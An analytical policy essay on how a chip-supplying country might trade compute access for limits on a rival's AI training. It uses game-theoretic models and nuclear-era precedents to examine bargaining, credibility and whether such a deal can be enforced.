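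The rival should wait if it sees a large enough chance that the supplier will later offer more than it has to. Suppose the rival holds off for one period without building, and thinks the supplier might then offer 0.42 instead of 0.32. It should wait if it puts the chance of this above about 13%, because it loses little by the delay. If a period without chips also left it slightly behind in AI, so that it lost 0.01 in every later period, the threshold would rise to about 23%. A rival might well expect a better offer if the supplier's government is about to change, or if the supplier's chip companies are lobbying for permission to sell.

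#### Demand more

An offer of the least the rival would accept gives it reason to ask for more. If the supplier responds by withdrawing the offer, the rival starts building and still averages 0.32, so it risks nothing by asking.

An offer of 0.37 gives the rival something to lose by asking for more. If it asks for 0.40 and the supplier walks away, it falls back to 0.32, so it should ask only if it thinks the supplier is more than about 60% likely to agree. This is a reason for the supplier to be somewhat generous, but only if the supplier really would walk away. If the rival expects the offer to stay open, it risks only a delay by asking for more.

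### How secrecy distorts the talks

The supplier bases its offer on how close it thinks the rival is to self-sufficiency, so the rival gains by seeming closer than it is. In the pricing example, a rival with five periods of work left would accept 0.28. If it convinced the supplier that it had only one period left, the supplier would offer 0.37.

The supplier should discount what the rival's officials and companies tell it. Huawei's public statements, for example, are open to interpretation. ABC News reported that when He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, was asked how its chips compared with those of its rivals, she said the company had found "pretty good solutions" and that only time would tell who was faster.

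A rival that exaggerates its progress too much may get no offer, because a supplier that believes the rival has already paid for its whole programme has nothing to gain from a deal. The rival does best if it seems able to finish quickly but would still save a lot of money by stopping.

The rival also has a reason to hide progress, because evidence of a breakthrough could lead the supplier to block the machines or materials behind it. A government may therefore boast about its finished chips while concealing who makes the memory inside them. So the supplier can't assume that the rival has made less progress than it claims.

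Actions that would set back a weaker rival are better evidence. A rival close to self-sufficiency loses little by turning down imported chips, while one far from it gives up computing power it badly needs. But even a refusal is ambiguous, because a government might accept a year of shortage to get better terms, or turn down imports to protect its own chipmakers. The rival could prove its progress by showing the supplier's engineers a working production line, though that would also show them what to restrict next.

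#### What a generous offer reveals

The supplier may also know things the rival doesn't, for example that smuggling is worse than the supplier has admitted, or that an ally is about to withdraw from the export controls. If the offer is unusually generous, the rival may conclude that the supplier expects to lose its leverage soon.

Suppose the rival thinks it has five periods of work left, and the supplier offers 0.37 when 0.28 would have been enough. The rival may infer that the supplier's intelligence agencies expect it to finish in one period. If it believes them, the minimum it will accept rises to 0.37. The supplier has then given up an extra 0.09 per period for a deal that the rival now considers barely worth accepting.

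In *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, Burnham (2025) interpreted the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 as a sign of growing fear about a trade dispute with China. Burnham works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and his reading doesn't show what Beijing concluded. But Chinese officials could easily have drawn the same inference.

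A supplier can reduce this problem by giving the rival another believable reason for its generosity, such as concern about accidents with powerful AI models. That reason is believable because a supplier could worry about accidents however well its controls were working.

### Why an advanced rival may bargain badly

In the discussion so far, the rival's bargaining position has improved as it got closer to making its own chips. The political scientist Tristan Volpe found nearly the opposite among countries with nuclear programmes in *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015). He studied governments that used their ability to make bomb material as leverage, mostly with the United States. They promised restraint if they got what they wanted, and hinted or threatened that they would build nuclear weapons if they didn't.

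As a nuclear programme advances, the threat becomes more serious, but the promise becomes harder to believe. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, concludes that a state bargains best soon after it learns to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium, the other main bomb material. He calls this a "sweet spot" between too little capability and too much. In an interview, NPS Foundation's *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, he compares the pattern to an upside-down U.

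Volpe gives two reasons why it becomes harder to strike a deal:

- **Reassurance costs more.** A state far from a bomb can freeze its programme, and other countries will have plenty of time to react if it restarts. A state that could build one quickly has to dismantle equipment, admit more inspectors and give others ways to punish it.
- **The programme gains supporters at home.** Its engineers learn by doing, its factories depend on one another, and the officials and officers who have invested in it want results. A government may then find it too costly to give up the programme, even if it doesn't want a bomb.

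A nuclear weapons programme can also be too young to give a country bargaining power. In 1975, South Korea tried to use the prospect of building a bomb as leverage with the United States, when it had signed contracts for a French reactor and a plant to separate plutonium. The United States threatened to end the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the contract.

#### Japan, North Korea and Iran

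Volpe's main cases cover three countries over more than half a century.

| Case | State of the programme | Promise of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1957 | Too early | None that mattered | The threat failed |
| Japan, 1964 | Early | Weak | Stalemate |
| Japan, 1972 | Early | Strong | The United States returned Okinawa |
| North Korea, 1993 | Early | Weak | Stalemate |
| North Korea, 1994 | Early | Strong | North Korea got energy aid |
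| North Korea, 2006 | Advanced | Weak | Sanctions |
| Iran, 2005 | Early | Weak | Stalemate |
| Iran, 2009 | Advanced | Weak | Sanctions |
| Iran, 2013 | Advanced | Strong | Temporary deal |

Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa and other islands, and its prime minister, Eisaku Sato, quietly linked their return to whether Japan would build nuclear weapons. Japan had little interest in a bomb, so it gave up little by promising not to build one. Its promise was also easy to believe, because its power stations depended on foreign suppliers that could punish it for breaking its word.

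**North Korea** lost Soviet support at the end of the Cold War and badly needed energy. In the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for energy aid. By late 2006 it had made much more plutonium and tested a bomb. The United States wanted it to disable its facilities before receiving much in return. In 2007 American negotiators offered rewards for each stage of dismantling. North Korea took some of the first steps and then stopped.

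**Iran** accepted a plan in 2009 to exchange enriched uranium for reactor fuel, but soon backed out. In November 2013, it agreed to limit its programme for six months in return for some sanctions relief, although the programme was far more advanced than in 2005. Volpe concedes that this agreement seems to challenge his theory. He attributes the deal to years of sanctions and the Supreme Leader's support for President Rouhani.

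Volpe also grants that Iran could arguably get more in 2015 for limiting enrichment than it could have got in 2004 for giving it up. He answers that Iran had sacrificed a lot to reach that point, so accepting even modest limits meant giving up more. His claim is therefore about the advancing state's net gain. The other side may have to concede more in a late deal, as Bas and Coe find, and the state that waited can still end up worse off than if it had made a deal early.

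The North Korean case has a more serious weakness. Volpe classes North Korea's 1994 promise as adequate, but by 2002 the United States had learned that North Korea was taking the deal's benefits while pursuing uranium enrichment in violation of it. Volpe himself writes that the deal gave North Korea room to work on enrichment and long-range missiles. His theory is therefore better at predicting whether a country will get a deal than whether it will comply.

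Three countries bargaining with the United States are also a small sample, but other research supports his emphasis on reassurance. Fuhrmann (2026) argues in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that countries can gain leverage from the ability to build a bomb if they can make the material, the stakes are high, and others trust that they aren't already building one.

#### What this implies for China

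Japan's dependence on foreign suppliers made its promise easier to believe, and China's dependence on imported chips could do the same for China's. Once China can supply itself, Washington might offer less for the same promise. China therefore has its own reason to make a deal early instead of waiting.

But in other respects China has already passed the early stage. Huawei and SMIC employ experienced engineers, and the government is planning data centres around domestic chips. Beijing would find it politically hard to stop this programme. It might more readily accept limits on AI training alone, because fewer people have built their careers on training runs larger than any done so far.

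Chipmaking also has no threshold as clear as having enough material for a bomb. A slightly better factory gives China slightly more computing power, and nobody can say exactly when its chip industry will be too advanced to bargain over.

### Offers to Moscow during the American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. They faced a choice much like a chip supplier's. They could offer the Soviet Union a deal while they were still ahead, or try to use their lead for as long as possible.

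In July 1945, Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, wanted to use the American head start in atomic weapons to press the Soviet Union to change its political system. By September he had decided that such demands would only cause resentment. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) instead proposed that the United States directly offer to stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to make any. The United States might also lock away its existing bombs and share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

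Stimson thought the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to make an atomic bomb. He cared less about the exact date than about whether the Soviets would be willing partners by then. He warned that if the United States negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would become more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb. He accepted that an early offer might help them build one a little sooner.

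Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy and successor, agreed in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that the limited time the Soviets would need to build a bomb should guide American policy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected them to need twenty years. According to a US Department of Energy history, he therefore thought the bomb would give the United States a long-term advantage. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just under four years after Stimson's memorandum.

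#### The plan that Washington offered

Truman's government did not make the offer Stimson had proposed. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and a group of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed an international agency that would own or control the world's uranium, atomic plants and weapons material. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the advisers accepted that the American monopoly could not last and that their plan would probably end it sooner.

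They proposed to give it up in stages. The agency would first take control of raw materials everywhere, including in the Soviet Union. American bombs, factories and secrets would follow on a schedule that the governments would negotiate. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have plants and a lead in making bombs. The offer came early, but the Soviet Union would have to open its territory first and would see the end of the American arsenal only later.

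Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added guaranteed punishment for violations and wanted a simple majority to decide on it, so that no country could veto it, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union could expect to lose such votes.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had, then discuss inspections. He also refused to give up the veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the next six months of talks as a debate in name only, because neither government changed its position. On December 31, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention effectively ended the plan, because the Soviet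 Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

#### Whether Moscow was waiting or would have refused anything

While the Soviet Union was officially asking for better terms, it was building a bomb as fast as it could. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, before Washington had made any offer, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. In October 1946, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspections.

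There is some evidence of Soviet flexibility. In November 1946, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto there, and one of its scientific advisers had recently warned that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection. The proposal may have been aimed at public opinion.

Gromyko also recalled that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If so, Stalin refused partly because he did not expect American leaders to hand over their bombs, and he might have answered differently if he had. But Truman probably could not have convinced him, and Congress seems even less likely to have agreed to give up the bombs.

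Moscow would probably have refused any terms that Washington was willing to offer, including Stimson's, so it wasn't just waiting for better ones. The failure to agree had many causes, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think that the two governments' mistrust and conflicting interests around the world would have been enough to prevent an agreement. They add that by mid-1946 the American government had itself given up whatever hope it had of reaching one.

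This warns a chip supplier that a rival may want the technology too much to be stopped by any offer the supplier would be willing to make. But the Soviet Union was not buying American bombs, so the United States had no supply to offer or withhold, whereas China can use imported chips immediately. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that private companies lead AI development, that AI is already a major part of the economy, and that compliance with limits on it is harder to check. So China has more to gain from a deal than Stalin did, but the United States would have more trouble enforcing one.

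### Chip sales with no AI limits attached

American chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026 give more recent evidence about Beijing's likely reply. Nvidia designed a weakened chip, the H20, to comply with export rules. Washington banned its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed the ban in July and required Nvidia to hand over 15% of the revenue. In December, Washington agreed to sales of the much better H200.

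It never asked China to limit its AI development. Phillips-Robins thought Trump had apparently won nothing in return for the H200. Trump had secured a trade truce with Xi six weeks earlier without offering the chips.

Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing the Chinese government for access to Nvidia's H200 chips, and Chinese developers regularly say a shortage of chips is the main thing holding them back. But ABC News reported that by the time Trump agreed to sell the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Sales stayed small, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping such chips to China.

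These events suggest that access to chips alone is not enough to make Beijing give up its industrial plans. It was willing to leave its own companies short of computing power, and accepting that kind of harm makes a claim of self-sufficiency more believable.

Even if China doesn't want H200 chips that come without conditions, it might still accept limits as part of an AI compute deal, because a deal could offer more than a sale. Officials could revoke the H200 licences at any time, whereas a deal might guarantee supply for years. A deal could also include newer chips, cloud access or limits on American AI development. Beijing may care about some of these more than about the H200.

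The sales also don't show why Beijing responded as it did, and no other public evidence from this episode clearly does either. Beijing could have been protecting Huawei's market, waiting for Blackwell chips, or avoiding dependence on a supplier it distrusted. A better offer would have changed its behaviour if it was waiting for Blackwell chips, but not if it wanted independence above almost everything else.

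Nor can the sales show whether China would comply with limits, since there were none to comply with.

### Whether Beijing can believe a promise of chips

We can learn more about the supplier from the changes in policy. *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration*, a December 2025 article in Just Security, argues that these changes give Chinese customers every reason to build relationships with suppliers like Huawei, whose deliveries don't depend on the latest deal in Washington.

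The risk that the supplier will later stop deliveries could decide whether the rival accepts. Suppose the rival has to give up something worth 0.6 at the start, for example by closing a memory factory, in return for an extra 0.12 per period in chips. If deliveries are certain, they are worth 1.2 to the rival, and it accepts. If there is a 20% chance after each period that the supplier will stop deliveries for good, they are worth only 0.43, and it refuses, as it would at any risk above about 11%. If the rival could quickly recover what it gave up, the same risk would matter much less.

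The supplier's policy reversals also give the rival a reason to wait. Within eight months of banning even the H20, Washington was willing to sell a much better chip. In the earlier example, the rival needed only a 13% chance of a better offer to make a short wait worthwhile. After 2025, Beijing could reasonably have estimated a much higher chance. But the American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres suggests that the next change may tighten controls instead.

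Just Security argued that after Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Xi knew Washington would bargain over its chip controls if offered enough in return. Xi could also still renew restrictions on rare earths, metals needed to make many electronic products. A rival with a threat like this is more likely to demand better terms than to accept the first offer.

The Persian Gulf chip deals are another warning. In May 2025, Trump announced partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that would involve millions of Nvidia chips. The first approvals came six months later and covered just 35,000 of the latest chips. The US commerce secretary had reportedly held them back until Emirati leaders acted on their promises to invest in the United States. Phillips-Robins suggests using the same method with China, releasing each batch only after progress on American demands. The United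 States would keep more leverage this way, but a Chinese official could see it as evidence that Washington adds conditions after announcing a deal.

When the United States reverses its export controls, its threats become less credible, as do its promises. For years Washington urged Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to accept lost sales, arguing that technology controls were vital to everyone's security. Phillips-Robins expects them to ask why they should keep losing sales if the United States sells advanced chips itself. If China doubts that these allies would join a new cut-off, it has less reason to accept a deal.

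It is less clear that American unreliability caused China's reluctance to buy. China made domestic chips a priority in 2014. The historian Chris Miller estimates that in almost every year since, China has invested as much as the entire CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided about $53 billion for the US chip industry. Washington also cut off Huawei in 2019, so the reversals of 2025 probably confirmed a suspicion Beijing already had, and a few years of steady supply might not remove it.

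Other countries also have reasons to doubt that Washington will keep its side of a bargain. Volpe assumes for most of his study that it will, but acknowledges that its adversaries often fear it won't. The United States repeatedly delayed deliveries it had promised North Korea. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, died after a Western military intervention.

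### The likeliest reply from Beijing

If the United States offered revocable chip licences today in exchange for limits on Chinese AI training, Beijing would probably ask for more. Relief from controls on chipmaking machines would be an obvious demand, since it is the hardest concession to take back. Beijing might also insist on equal limits for American companies. If Washington refused, Beijing could let a few leading laboratories buy chips to fill gaps while it continued to support Huawei.

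China would be more likely to accept a larger offer with reliable delivery, but it would probably keep building its own chips even if it accepted. It has already paid for much of its programme and has little reason to trust American supply. It therefore seems unlikely to comply fully with a ban on new chip factories. Compliance with limits on AI training is more plausible, at least while imported chips remain valuable.

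China's response depends on what its leaders believe about their chip industry. If they expect to be self-sufficient within two years, they have little reason to accept limits now and would probably wait. If they privately expect a shortage until the mid-2030s and think advanced AI will arrive sooner, they might accept terms they would dismiss in public.

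## Testing whether the deal outlasts self-sufficiency

Suppose Beijing accepts a deal and complies for as long as it needs imported chips. In the five-year scenario, that need ends in about late 2031. Whether China then keeps to its limits on AI training depends on what it could gain by breaking them and what it could still lose.

### When a side keeps its word

Breaking a deal usually brings a quick gain and a slow loss. The rival might finish a forbidden training run within months, then go without the deal's benefits for years. It prefers to keep the deal if

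**gain from breaking ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × loss in each later period.**

The fraction δ/(1 − δ) is the sum of the weights the rival gives to later losses, which are δ for a loss in the next period, δ² for the same loss one period later, and so on. With δ at 0.8, the sum is 4, so a rival that gains 1 by breaking the deal will stay only if leaving means losing at least 0.25 in every later period.

Trade deals have to pass the same test. Governments can cooperate only if each expects to lose more from a later breakdown in cooperation than it would gain immediately by cheating (Bagwell 2009, *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information*).

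The values in the table are relative to the rival's gain from breaking the deal, which is set at 1. The supplier's restraint is any limit it accepts on its own AI development. A reserved benefit is something the supplier provides after the rival becomes self-sufficient, and only while the rival complies.

| What the rival loses per period by leaving | Before self-sufficiency | Afterwards | Afterwards, with a reserved benefit |
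|---|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Supplier's restraint | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Reserved benefit | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total per period | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| All later periods together (× 4) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Rival's choice | Stays | Leaves | Stays |

The rival leaves after self-sufficiency even though it still values the supplier's restraint just as much. A reserved benefit of 0.05 would be just enough to keep it in the deal. The other 0.05 is a safety margin that would cover the case where imported chips become worthless to it.

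Powell describes a similar problem between political parties. Two parties may both do better by leaving each other's laws alone. But a party that will seldom hold office can do little to punish its opponent for overturning its laws, so the opponent overturns them. Once the rival no longer needs the supplier's chips, the supplier can do similarly little to punish it for breaking the deal.

### How easily the answer changes

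The result depends heavily on the rival's patience. With δ at 0.9, the later losses add up to nine times one period's loss instead of four, and the rival stays in the deal after self-sufficiency without any reserved benefit. With δ at 0.7, they add up to only 2.3 times. The rival then has to stand to lose about 0.43 per period to stay, so the supplier would need to reserve 0.23. Nobody can measure a government's patience this precisely, which is a reason to reserve more than the calculation requires.

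Slow detection weakens the deal even more. Suppose the supplier needs two periods instead of one to notice a breach, and the rival gains 1 in each period until then. The rival's gain rises to 1.8, and its losses start a period later. It would now stay in the deal only if it lost at least 0.56 per period after being caught, slightly more than the 0.55 it loses even while it depends on imported chips. Better inspections can therefore help as much as a large reserved benefit.

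The calculation also assumes that the supplier ends the deal for good after a breach. Suppliers lose sales during a cut-off, so the rival may expect this one to relent. If the rival expects to lose 0.55 in each of three periods before the supplier restores the deal, its total loss is 1.07, and it only just complies. If it expects the deal to be restored after two periods, its total loss is 0.79, and it breaks the deal even though it still needs the chips. Washington's reversals since 2022 make an early restoration easy to imagine.

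Bagwell finds a related problem in trade. A government that sets a low tariff may reveal that its industries put little pressure on it, and its partners may conclude that it wouldn't retaliate effectively if they cheated. Some governments may therefore keep tariffs higher than they would like to hide this weakness. Similarly, a chip supplier that shows how badly its companies want Chinese sales makes its threat of a long cut-off less believable.

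### Finding a benefit the rival will still want

A reserved benefit has to be something a self-sufficient rival can't easily provide for itself, so promising more chips wouldn't work. The supplier could instead keep its markets open to the rival's AI products or accept tighter limits on its own AI development. It could also share warnings about accidents and stolen models, which would still be useful to a country with plenty of chips.

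The supplier has to pass the test too. Suppose it would gain 0.6 by dropping its own restraint, and the rival's compliance is worth 0.20 to it in each period. With δ at 0.8, it would lose 0.8 over all later periods by leaving the deal, so it stays. Now suppose that providing the reserved benefit, which gives the rival a reason to comply, lowers the supplier's payoff by 0.08 per period. The deal is then worth only 0.12 per period to the supplier, or 0.48 over all later periods. This is less than the 0.6 it would gain by dropping its restraint, so it leaves.

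If providing the same benefit set the supplier back by only 0.03, the supplier would lose 0.68 by leaving, so it would stay. The best reserved benefits are therefore worth much more to the rival than what the supplier gives up to provide them. Shared warnings are probably one example. Market access might also do little harm to the supplier's economy as a whole, but its AI companies would lobby against the extra competition.

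### Paying early or paying late

A supplier whose leverage is fading has good reason to provide benefits early, while the rival will still accept less. But to make the deal self-enforcing, the supplier has to hold some benefits back until after its main bargaining tool has lost its value. This conflict is the central difficulty in designing such a deal.

When it signs, the rival may care little about when the benefit arrives. If self-sufficiency is five periods away and the reserved benefit of 0.10 per period starts then, a rival with a δ of 0.8 values that promise at about 0.16 today, the same as a single payment of 0.16 at signing. Five periods later, the single payment gives the rival no reason to stay in the deal, whereas the promised benefit gives it 0.4 more to lose by leaving.

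#### Investors who fear seizure

Economists developed the argument for late payment by studying foreign companies whose property a host government might seize. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites earlier research showing that governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up their holdings between 1960 and 1976. In the paper's model, a company invests in a country every period and shares the output with the host government. The host could instead seize all of a period's output, but the company would then never invest there again.

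1. Suppose the company pays the host the same share each year. If it invests a lot, the host may prefer to seize the large output at once, so the company has to keep its investment small.
2. The company now postpones some of the payments. A host that cares only about their total discounted value is just as willing to cooperate today, so the company can keep investing as much as before.
3. As the postponed payments come closer, the host has more to lose by seizing the output. The company can safely invest more, which produces more for both to share.

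Investment therefore starts low and grows until it reaches the most efficient level or the host is receiving all the expected profit. The argument still works if the host dislikes risk, but not too strongly. In the published version, Thomas and Worrall (1994) connect the company's declining prospects to what the economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain", in which a host demands more once an investor has sunk its money into the country.

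A chip supplier that followed this model would begin with a small amount of computing power and add more for each period of compliance. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) derive a similar schedule for a buyer who doesn't know a seller's costs. A high-cost seller may be tempted to trade large volumes at high prices early on and then walk away. The buyer can prevent this by delaying more of the payment and increasing the volume gradually.

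But the basic conditions in Thomas and Worrall's model don't change over time, so money is as useful to the host in the tenth year as in the first. Chips will be worth far less to the rival once it can make its own, so a promise to deliver most of them after 2031 would give it little incentive to keep the deal. The supplier can delay the rival's reward until after self-sufficiency only by offering something other than chips.

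#### Why the side that can cheat ends up with more

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, shows that late payment suits a wide range of relationships in which one side can break the current agreement and the other can't. In one of his examples, an employee could take this month's wage and shirk, while the employer can refuse to renew but has to honour this month's terms.

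Ray proves that every efficient deal of this kind eventually reaches a phase that gives the employee as much as any such deal could. Until then, the employee works harder and harder but gets little or nothing beyond the minimum. The employer's bargaining strength affects only how long this initial phase lasts. It can be long if the employer is strong, and it doesn't occur if the employee has all the bargaining power.

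If the rival is the side that might cheat, the terms should improve for the rival over time. The supplier would get most of the gains at first, and a supplier with a lot of leverage could make that phase longer. This is almost the opposite of a generous early offer.

Ray's result depends on several conditions, and the chip dispute doesn't clearly meet them:

- **The payer has to keep paying.** The employer's immediate profit rises through the initial phase and then drops to zero, which is when it would most like to find a new employee. Ray suggests that it might keep its word if replacing the employee is costly, or if other workers would hear about a betrayal. The supplier can't replace its rival, but its other customers would be watching.
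- **Only one side can break the current terms.** Both governments can break an AI compute deal. Ray conjectures that when several parties might cheat, the deal eventually serves those parties efficiently, but this doesn't settle which of them should get more.
- **Cheating has to be tempting.** If both sides are patient enough to comply anyway, the payments don't have to move towards the rival over time.
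- **Both sides care equally about the future.** Ray cites work by Lehrer and Pauzner in which an efficient deal rewards the impatient side early and the patient side late. If China is the more patient side, this strengthens the case for paying it late.

The first two conditions are the most serious for the United States. A rival that expects to receive only half of a reserved benefit will value 0.10 at 0.05, which leaves no safety margin in the example.

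#### A lasting deal is harder to negotiate

Making the deal last longer can also make it slower to reach. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two governments that first bargain over the terms of a deal and then decide in each period whether to keep them. Governments that care a lot about the future find the deal easier to keep, because they would lose more by cheating. But they will also live with its terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

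This is awkward for a supplier whose leverage shrinks during the talks. A temporary agreement might be quicker to sign because less depends on getting its terms exactly right, but its known end date creates a new problem.

### How a known end date can undo the whole deal

Suppose there is no reserved benefit, so both sides know that the rival will leave when it becomes self-sufficient. Cooperation may fail even before then. To see why, consider a rival deciding whether to break the deal now or one period later. If δ is 0.8, waiting reduces the present value of its gain from 1 to 0.8, but the rival also receives one more period of benefits from the deal.

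1. In the last period before self-sufficiency, waiting would earn the rival 0.20 in the next period, worth 0.16 today. That is less than 0.2, so it breaks the deal a period early.
2. One period before that, waiting would earn it 0.55, worth 0.44 today. It would like to wait.
3. But the supplier can work out that the rival is about to break the deal. It has no reason to deliver chips or restrain itself in a period when it will get nothing back, so it stops first.
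4. The rival foresees this. Waiting now earns it nothing and still costs 0.2, so it breaks the deal immediately.
5. The same reasoning applies to the period before, and so on back to the start.

The rival's temptation alone would shorten the deal by one period. The deal collapses completely because each side expects the other to leave and tries to leave first. Game theorists call this *unravelling*. The textbook chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the standard case, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If they play a known number of times, both cheat in every round. Thomas and Worrall's investors face the same problem. A host would certainly seize everything in a known final period, so a company that foresaw this wouldn't invest.

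Real governments are unlikely to reason backwards through ten years this precisely, but they can recognise the last year or two of a deal, and may then start to hold back chips, delay inspections or prepare secret training runs.

#### When nobody knows the date

Uncertainty about when the rival will become self-sufficient can protect the deal. Suppose that in each period there is some chance that this happens before the next one, which would end the deal. The rival still gives up 0.2 by waiting, but it gains the usual 0.44 if the deal survives, so it waits unless it thinks the deal has more than about a 55% chance of ending. The deal continues as long as the supplier also has enough to gain from another period.

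This works fully only if the date of self-sufficiency is open-ended and both sides stay uncertain about it. If they are certain that it will arrive by 2036 at the latest, they can reason backwards from 2036. If a Chinese company began making high-bandwidth memory in volume, both sides could go from seeing self-sufficiency as a vague prospect to expecting it by a particular date within months, and the deal might fail well before the new chips were ready.

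The rival will usually know more about its own progress than the supplier does. If the rival alone knows when it will become self-sufficient, the supplier keeps delivering, and the deal lasts longer than it would if both knew. But it ends with a breach that surprises the supplier. In the example, the rival would break its promise one period before self-sufficiency, while the supplier still thought the threat of a cut-off was working.

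#### When both still want something afterwards

A lasting shared interest is a better protection because neither side then expects the deal to end. With the reserved benefit of 0.10, the rival always has at least 0.30 per period to lose. It therefore stays in the deal after becoming self-sufficient, so neither side has a reason to leave earlier. The supplier's restraint could keep the rival in the deal without the reserved benefit if that restraint were worth 0.25 to the rival instead of 0.15.

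Even a deal with a fixed end date can hold until then if what follows depends on whether both sides kept it. Suppose that after 2031 the two governments could either warn each other about dangerous AI models or keep such information to themselves. Neither gains by sharing alone, so it would be stable for both to withhold. If sharing is also stable once both do it, they can make it conditional on both having kept the deal until its last day. Each government would then face a credible threat of losing the other's warnings if it cheated near the end.

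The weakness of this plan is that both governments might want the warnings so much that they would keep sharing them even after a breach. A shared interest can hold a deal together only if the two sides would really stop cooperating on it when one of them cheats. Preventing a common disaster is an excellent reason to talk, but threatening to stop cooperating on it may do little to deter cheating.

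### Which concessions the supplier can take back

The supplier can punish a breach only by withdrawing something, so the form of its concessions matters as well as their timing.

| Concession | What the supplier can withdraw | What the rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | All of it, within a day | The models it has already trained |
| Chip shipments | Future deliveries | The chips it has received, until they are out of date |
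| Chipmaking tools | Future machines, parts and repairs | The machines, and its experience of using them |
| Know-how | Only lessons not yet given | Everything it has learned |

The rival can lose much more from a cloud shutoff than from a halt in chip shipments. Suppose each form of access is worth 0.40 per period to the rival. If the supplier shuts off the cloud, the rival loses the full 0.40 from the next period onwards, which adds up to 1.6 with δ at 0.8. If the supplier stops shipping chips, the rival still has its old ones. Its total loss is about 1.3 if those chips lose half their usefulness each period, and 0.57 if they lose a tenth.

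Old chips lose value fastest for a country trying to train the world's best models, because the computing power needed grows quickly. They stay useful longer for a country that mainly wants to run finished models for offices and factories. A threat to stop shipments would therefore do more to deter an ambitious rival than one content to be slightly behind.

Cloud access would also put the rival's most important work in data centers that the supplier could close or spy on, so the rival would value the access less and ask for more of it. The two sides might compromise on a modest stock of chips inside the rival's territory and a larger amount of rented computing power.

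Chipmaking tools are a poor way to enforce a deal because they bring the rival closer to self-sufficiency. The supplier does keep some influence after delivery, since complex machines need parts and expert repairs.

#### Concessions that nobody can reverse

Some cooperation has to be irreversible. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies two sides that can increase their cooperation but never reduce it, as when two enemies destroy weapons that would be very hard to rebuild. Neither side can punish the other by withdrawing cooperation, so it can only refuse to take the next step. If they cooperated fully on the first day, there would be no next step to refuse, and each would be tempted to let the other go first.

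The two sides therefore have to move gradually. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, δ is 0.8 and the ideal level of cooperation is 1. The best the two sides can do is start at 0.40, then move to 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. They approach 0.80 but never reach it, because the benefits near the ideal are too small to outweigh the temptation to stop. With a different pattern of benefits, patient sides can approach the ideal, but those below a certain level of patience can't cooperate at all.

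A supplier that has to share know-how or tools should likewise divide them into small steps and always have another one to offer. Foreign investors have done this. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies built in stages, even though this was less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when host governments pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled a Canadian tar sands project in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages. One executive said the company wanted to make sure "the incentives are still there".

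The supplier should also avoid withdrawing everything at once. In 1963 the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the oil and petrol distribution facilities of American companies. According to Thomas and Worrall, Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the others because it had no more aid to lose. World trade rules instead allow a government to answer a broken promise by withdrawing concessions of roughly equal value. A chip supplier could similarly reduce the rival's cloud access by a tenth for a late report and reserve a complete cut-off for a forbidden training run.

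### What the supplier still has if the deal ends

The rival's concessions also differ in how much of their value survives a breach.

| What the rival gives | What remains after it leaves |
|---|---|
| A pause in large training runs | The time already gained, but no more |
| Data about its chips and data centres | A record that becomes less accurate as it adds chips |
| Access for inspectors | Trained staff and tested methods |
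| Monitoring devices on its chips | Only the devices it can't remove or disable |
| A delay to new chip factories | The time it needs to catch up |
| A promise about future models | Nothing |

A pause is worth more if the supplier's country uses the time well. Suppose the rival stops large training runs for two years, and companies in the supplier's country spend that time learning to control their own models or fixing weaknesses in power grids and banks. Those improvements would remain even if the rival resumed training. If the companies do nothing special with that time, the pause may only delay the same danger, and the rival's researchers may have found cheaper training methods in the meantime.

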